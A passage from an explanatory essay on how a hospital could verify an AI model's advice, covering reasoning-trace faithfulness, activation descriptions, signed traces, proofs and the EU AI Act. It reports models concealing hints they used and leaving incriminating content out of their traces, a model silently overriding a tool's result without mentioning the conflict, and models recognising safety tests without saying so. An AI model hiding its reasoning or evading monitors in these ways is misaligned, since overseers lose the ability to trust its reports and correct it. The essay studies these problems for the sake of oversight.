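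The likely explanation is that a model can copy an answer without writing about it, but has to write out a calculation that is too long for one pass through the network. Emmons and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2025 and tested it only on Google's Gemini models. The new experiment doesn't show whether a model failed to work out the complex hint or worked it out and ignored it.

A trace would probably reveal a complicated scheme to change a patient's orders, but it is much less likely to reveal that the model copied an old note or went along with a doctor's leading question. These last two dangers seem more common in a hospital.

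The results also varied between models. Writing a trace raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy on hints that required long multiplication by at most 12 percentage points, compared with 44 to 56 for GPT-5.5, so one model may be able to do silently what another has to write out. Dhoot and colleagues tested four training stages of one open model, OLMo 3, and found that it concealed hints least after it had learned to imitate worked examples. After the next stage, which trained it on preferred answers, it followed hints less often but concealed them more. Evidence of faithfulness therefore applies only to the version of the model that was tested.

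#### When the model settles on an answer

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when a model's activations indicated a settled answer with when that answer appeared in its reasoning trace. Across nine open models and seven sets of problems, the two times often differed, usually because the trace continued after the model had settled on an answer. A doctor reading such a trace might see a careful discussion of kidney function that had no effect on the model's advice.

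The newest models may be harder to monitor by reading their traces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its traces, and concludes that auditors also need other methods.

### Descriptions of activations

One such method translates activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of models to do this. One reads an activation and writes a description of it. The other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, measured by

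1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

A pair that scores 0 does no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 is perfect. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This measure does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the descriptions stay in fluent English because of how training starts and an added penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contained false claims at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source that the text did not mention. A description of the hospital's model might correctly indicate that it was processing bleeding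 risk but wrongly add that the patient had once had a stroke.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured this weakness on one published pair. The reconstructing model served as the judge because it can compare each description with the real activation, which a human reader cannot do. It ranked the right description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. That result comes from only 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 73% and includes the 50% expected from guessing.

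These cases were easy because anyone could settle the disputed claims by reading the conversation. Claims about what a model intends would be harder to check. The descriptions are therefore best used to suggest what to investigate, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also recommend.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a related method, in which a language model takes another model's activations as input and answers people's questions about that model, such as what its hidden instructions were. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's written confidence does not reflect the uncertainty in its own activations, so readers can't rely on an answer just because the oracle marks it as confident.

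### What a signed trace proves

Some providers protect reasoning traces with cryptography. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, describes a "signature" attached to each block of reasoning that a Claude model returns. The signature contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer's software sends it back with the next message, and Anthropic's servers check that Claude generated the reasoning. The customer can read at most a summary written by a different model, and recent models omit the summary by default.

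In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a cryptographer reports that the servers rejected blocks with altered ciphertext but accepted unaltered blocks in other conversations and even other accounts. Newer Claude models have stricter checks, which compare returned blocks with the preceding conversation. Blocks from four of these models work only in the account that produced them or a linked one.

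The blog post also reports no sign of an ordinary digital signature, so the hospital apparently can't verify a block itself and can only send it back to see whether Anthropic accepts it. When a customer returns a block that came without a summary, the servers ignore any text added to the readable field, so acceptance is no evidence that the words displayed with a block are genuine.

Suppose a provider publishes a model's full trace with a digital signature. A patient's record contains an old template field that reads "Interactions: none". The model follows it and answers that an antibiotic is "safe with warfarin", but its trace discusses the antibiotic's chemistry and omits the field. The signature is valid, attestation confirms the approved version, and replay gives the answer a perfect score, even though the trace misstates why the model gave that answer.

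To find this out, the hospital could delete the field and run the same model again with the same random seed. If the answer changed to "avoid", the trace had left out something that affected the answer. The signature would still be useful after an accident, because neither the hospital nor the provider could replace the original trace with one that made it look better.

### Proving that the rules were followed

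People disagree about whether readable explanations are needed. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing a program's code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that it makes decisions fairly. Readers may not understand the code, and they can't tell whether the organisation used it. An organisation can instead commit to its rule in advance, without revealing it, and later give each person a zero-knowledge proof that it applied that rule to their case. Disclosure can also expose private data or help people game the system.

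Such a proof establishes what the paper calls procedural regularity. Suppose the hospital uses a program to decide who gets an early appointment at its anticoagulation clinic. A rejected patient could use the proof to check that the hospital fixed the rule before seeing any applications and applied the same rule to everybody. Publishing the code would not prove either point.

The strongest objection is that a bad rule can be applied consistently. Kroll and colleagues accept this, and they also discuss building substantive requirements, such as non-discrimination, into the program. That works better for a short formula than for a language model, whose "rule" is billions of weights. A proof that the model used the same weights for every patient would rule out favouritism by the staff, but it would not show whether the model treats patients worse if they write poor English, which people can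 test for only once someone suspects it.

### Who has read the proof?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, doubted that people could come to trust proofs about software. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to others, simplified it and used the result in their own work. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so hardly anybody does this with them, and errors can go unnoticed.

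Proof checkers are the strongest answer to this argument. The core of a checker can be a few thousand lines of code. Many experts can examine it and use it on thousands of unrelated proofs, so they come to trust it through the social process that De Millo and colleagues described. People then don't need to read each long proof.

In 1998, for example, the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales and a team of collaborators finished a computer-checked version in 2014, which verified the calculations that the referees could not.

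AI-written proofs rely on the same division of labour, in which people read only the theorem and its definitions. Checking a proof this way differs in important ways from having a regulator read the requirements for the hospital's model while machines confirm that the model meets them.

Mathematicians agreed on what the Kepler conjecture meant long before anyone proved it, but there is no agreed formal definition of good medical advice. A proved theorem also stays proved, while the hospital's model is used on new patients every day and medical guidelines change.

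A proof also doesn't have to be faithful, since the theorem is just as true if an AI found it by luck and wrote the argument afterwards. The hospital can sometimes check an answer in the same way. If the model cites a drug interaction, a pharmacist can look it up, and what caused the model to mention it hardly matters for that answer. But the cause matters for the next patient, because a model that copies old notes will fail when a note is wrong, however good its earlier arguments were.

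### Abstract programs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof can establish facts about a program as an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process. Only observation and experiment can show whether the chip behaves as the proof assumes, so no proof can guarantee what a real machine will do. Rowhammer's bit flips are an example of hardware violating such assumptions.

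Supporters of verification can reply that all engineering relies on assumptions that calculations can't guarantee. The equations for a bridge don't guarantee that the steel is sound, but an inspector can use them to work out what strength to test for. Similarly, a proof about a hypervisor replaces a vague worry about the whole system with a list of assumptions that people can examine.

A zero-knowledge proof of a model's output gives somewhat more assurance because it concerns one finished computation, not what a machine will do in future. If a damaged chip multiplied two numbers incorrectly during that computation, the proof should fail. The hospital still needs a working computer to check the proof, but it can repeat the check on a second computer from another manufacturer. Fetzer's distinction still holds, but the physical assumption here is small and easy to test.

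### Reasons that a patient can dispute

A patient who is refused a treatment may have little use for a proof file. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, argue that an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what would have to change to get a different result. They recommend statements of the form "if this fact had been different, the decision would have been different". For example, the clinic could tell the patient that the program would have offered an early appointment if the last blood reading had been above 4. The patient could then point out that the reading is out of date.

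The most serious problem with this approach is that an understandable reason can be false. The hint experiments show that a model can give plausible reasons for an answer it copied. A patient who receives a fluent but unfaithful explanation may be less likely to complain than one who receives no explanation.

One response is that institutions give reasons partly so that others can hold them to those reasons. A court of appeal checks whether a judge's stated reasons support the ruling, without examining the judge's brain, and the judge has to stand by those reasons. If a doctor adopts the model's reason and signs it, the patient can challenge the doctor, whatever happened inside the model. This works only if the doctor has assessed the reason, and it does not help the hospital find out why the model keeps making the same mistake.

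Machines can also test counterfactual explanations directly. The hospital can change the blood reading in a copy of the record, run the approved version again and see whether the decision changes. This test can confirm the explanation for this patient, but not for anyone else.

### Dividing the work

Each of these arguments concerns a different question, so they conflict less than they appear to. The table lists some of the hospital's questions and who or what can answer each one.

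| Question about the hospital's model | Machine check | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the approved version? | Attestation, replay or a cryptographic proof | The decision to approve that version |
| Did the chip calculate correctly? | Checksums, replay or a cryptographic proof | Very little |
| Did the interaction check run before the order? | A log written by the gateway | The decision to make the check compulsory |
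| Has anybody edited the trace? | A digital signature or a hash chain | Very little |
| Did an old note change the answer? | Running the model again without the note | The suspicion that the note mattered |
| Is the stated reason sound? | A search of a drug database, for listed interactions | A pharmacist's judgement |
| Is one dangerous answer in a thousand acceptable? | A signed test score as evidence of the rate | The regulator's decision |
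| Is something wrong that nobody has thought of? | None | Attention to odd answers and complaints |

#### How machine checks help readers

Faithfulness varies between models and between stages of training, so a study of version 3's traces is weak evidence about version 4's. If the cloud company updates the model without telling anybody, doctors may keep trusting its traces for reasons that no longer apply. Attestation or replay would detect the change.

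Machines can also check far more answers than people can. If the hospital asks 50,000 questions a year and a reviewer needs five minutes for each trace, reading them all would take about 4,200 hours, which is more than two full-time jobs. Programs can check the version and the log for every answer, while reviewers read a sample.

Secrecy is another obstacle that machines can reduce. A developer is unlikely to give a hospital the weights and activations it would need to produce descriptions itself. The model that writes the descriptions could instead run in the same trusted execution environment (TEE) as the hospital's model and release only its text and an attestation report. The hospital would then know which activations the description came from, but not whether its details were true.

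#### How people help machines

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. The weights were exactly what training had produced, so integrity checks would have passed. People noticed the odd answers and used activation descriptions to look for a cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, in the Russian case, the descriptions suggested the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to search the training data, where they found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not. Now that people know about this fault, a program could search a whole dataset for it.

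In another of their cases, different methods could handle different parts of the problem. A user asked the model to solve a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. A program that compared the tool's log with the answer could have found the mismatch. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate interpretability method supported this. People still had to decide whether the behaviour was a problem. It was harmless here, but it could be fatal if a model silently replaced a laboratory result with its own estimate.

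People can also use descriptions to question a test result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that a model recognised safety tests even when it wrote nothing about being tested. These signs appeared much less often in ordinary use. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of employees' coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. A regulator could look for these signs before relying on a signed safety score.

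### When the combination fails

#### A pass mark mistaken for safety

A hospital might display a green tick and the word "verified" beside each AI answer. The tick might mean only that the approved version of the system produced the text, but a busy doctor could easily think the advice itself had been checked. The proof-of-guardrail paper warns against the same confusion. A label such as "Answer from approved version 3" would be more accurate.

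A signed trace could make the problem worse. A doctor might be sceptical of a chatbot's explanation, but less so if it were cryptographically signed. The signature is no reason to believe the explanation, since it protects unfaithful traces as well as faithful ones.

#### Evidence that few people can read

The hospital's staff can't read a security processor's measurements or hundreds of thousands of lines of proof, so they rely on a few specialists, who may work for the chip maker or the cloud company. Publishing the checking programs helps only if somebody independent has the time and money to examine them.

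Even evidence in English can become hard to read. Davies and Bearman describe a recent OpenAI report that printed plain-language interpretations beside extracts from its agents' traces, presumably because readers could not follow the originals. They propose that an AI model, calibrated against human ratings, would score traces for readability from 0 to 4. The activation descriptions have a similar problem, because their writing quality fell steadily during training.

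#### An AI checking a similar AI

People can't read everything, so AI models often check the explanations too. In the work on activation descriptions, both models in each pair began as copies of the model being described. Another Claude model wrote the summaries used to start the training, and a third judged whether the claims in the finished descriptions were true. Dhoot and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge Gemini 3 Flash's traces so that the model wouldn't judge its own, but the two models are from the same family.

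This kind of check can fail when the checker makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose 10% of explanations are false. If the checker misses one in five of these, then 2% of all explanations are false but still pass. If the checker had similar training, shares the first model's blind spots and misses four in five, that figure rises to 8%, and the hospital sees the same pass mark in both cases.

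To check the AI marker, two of the researchers judged by hand whether each of 186 activation descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a test. They agreed with the marker 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the marker interprets descriptions as people do, but not that the descriptions are true.

A better check uses something outside the family of models. The hospital could compare a claim with the patient's record, run the model again after changing one fact, or ask a pharmacist who has not seen the AI's verdict.

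### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires both automatic logging and human oversight for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor how the system works in use.

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. The instructions must also explain how to collect and interpret the logs, and describe any features that help to explain the output.

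Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. On July 24, the EU published an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include triage of emergency patients. The trade association Leaseurope gives August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products. A tool that advises doctors on drug interactions would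 probably count as a medical device and fall under the 2028 date.

The three articles leave gaps that the methods in earlier sections could fill. Article 12 requires logs but not hash chains or an outside party to hold the hashes, so a provider could comply with a log that it can rewrite undetected. Article 13 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, but not to prove that the hospital is using the version that achieved it. Article 14 intends the doctor to interpret the output correctly, which a doctor who relies on an unfaithful trace will find hard to do.

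Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role, but it covers only Annex III uses, so it may not apply to the drug-interaction tool. Other articles require providers and users to keep the logs for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. If a patient complains a year after a harmful prescription, the hospital may already have deleted the logs.
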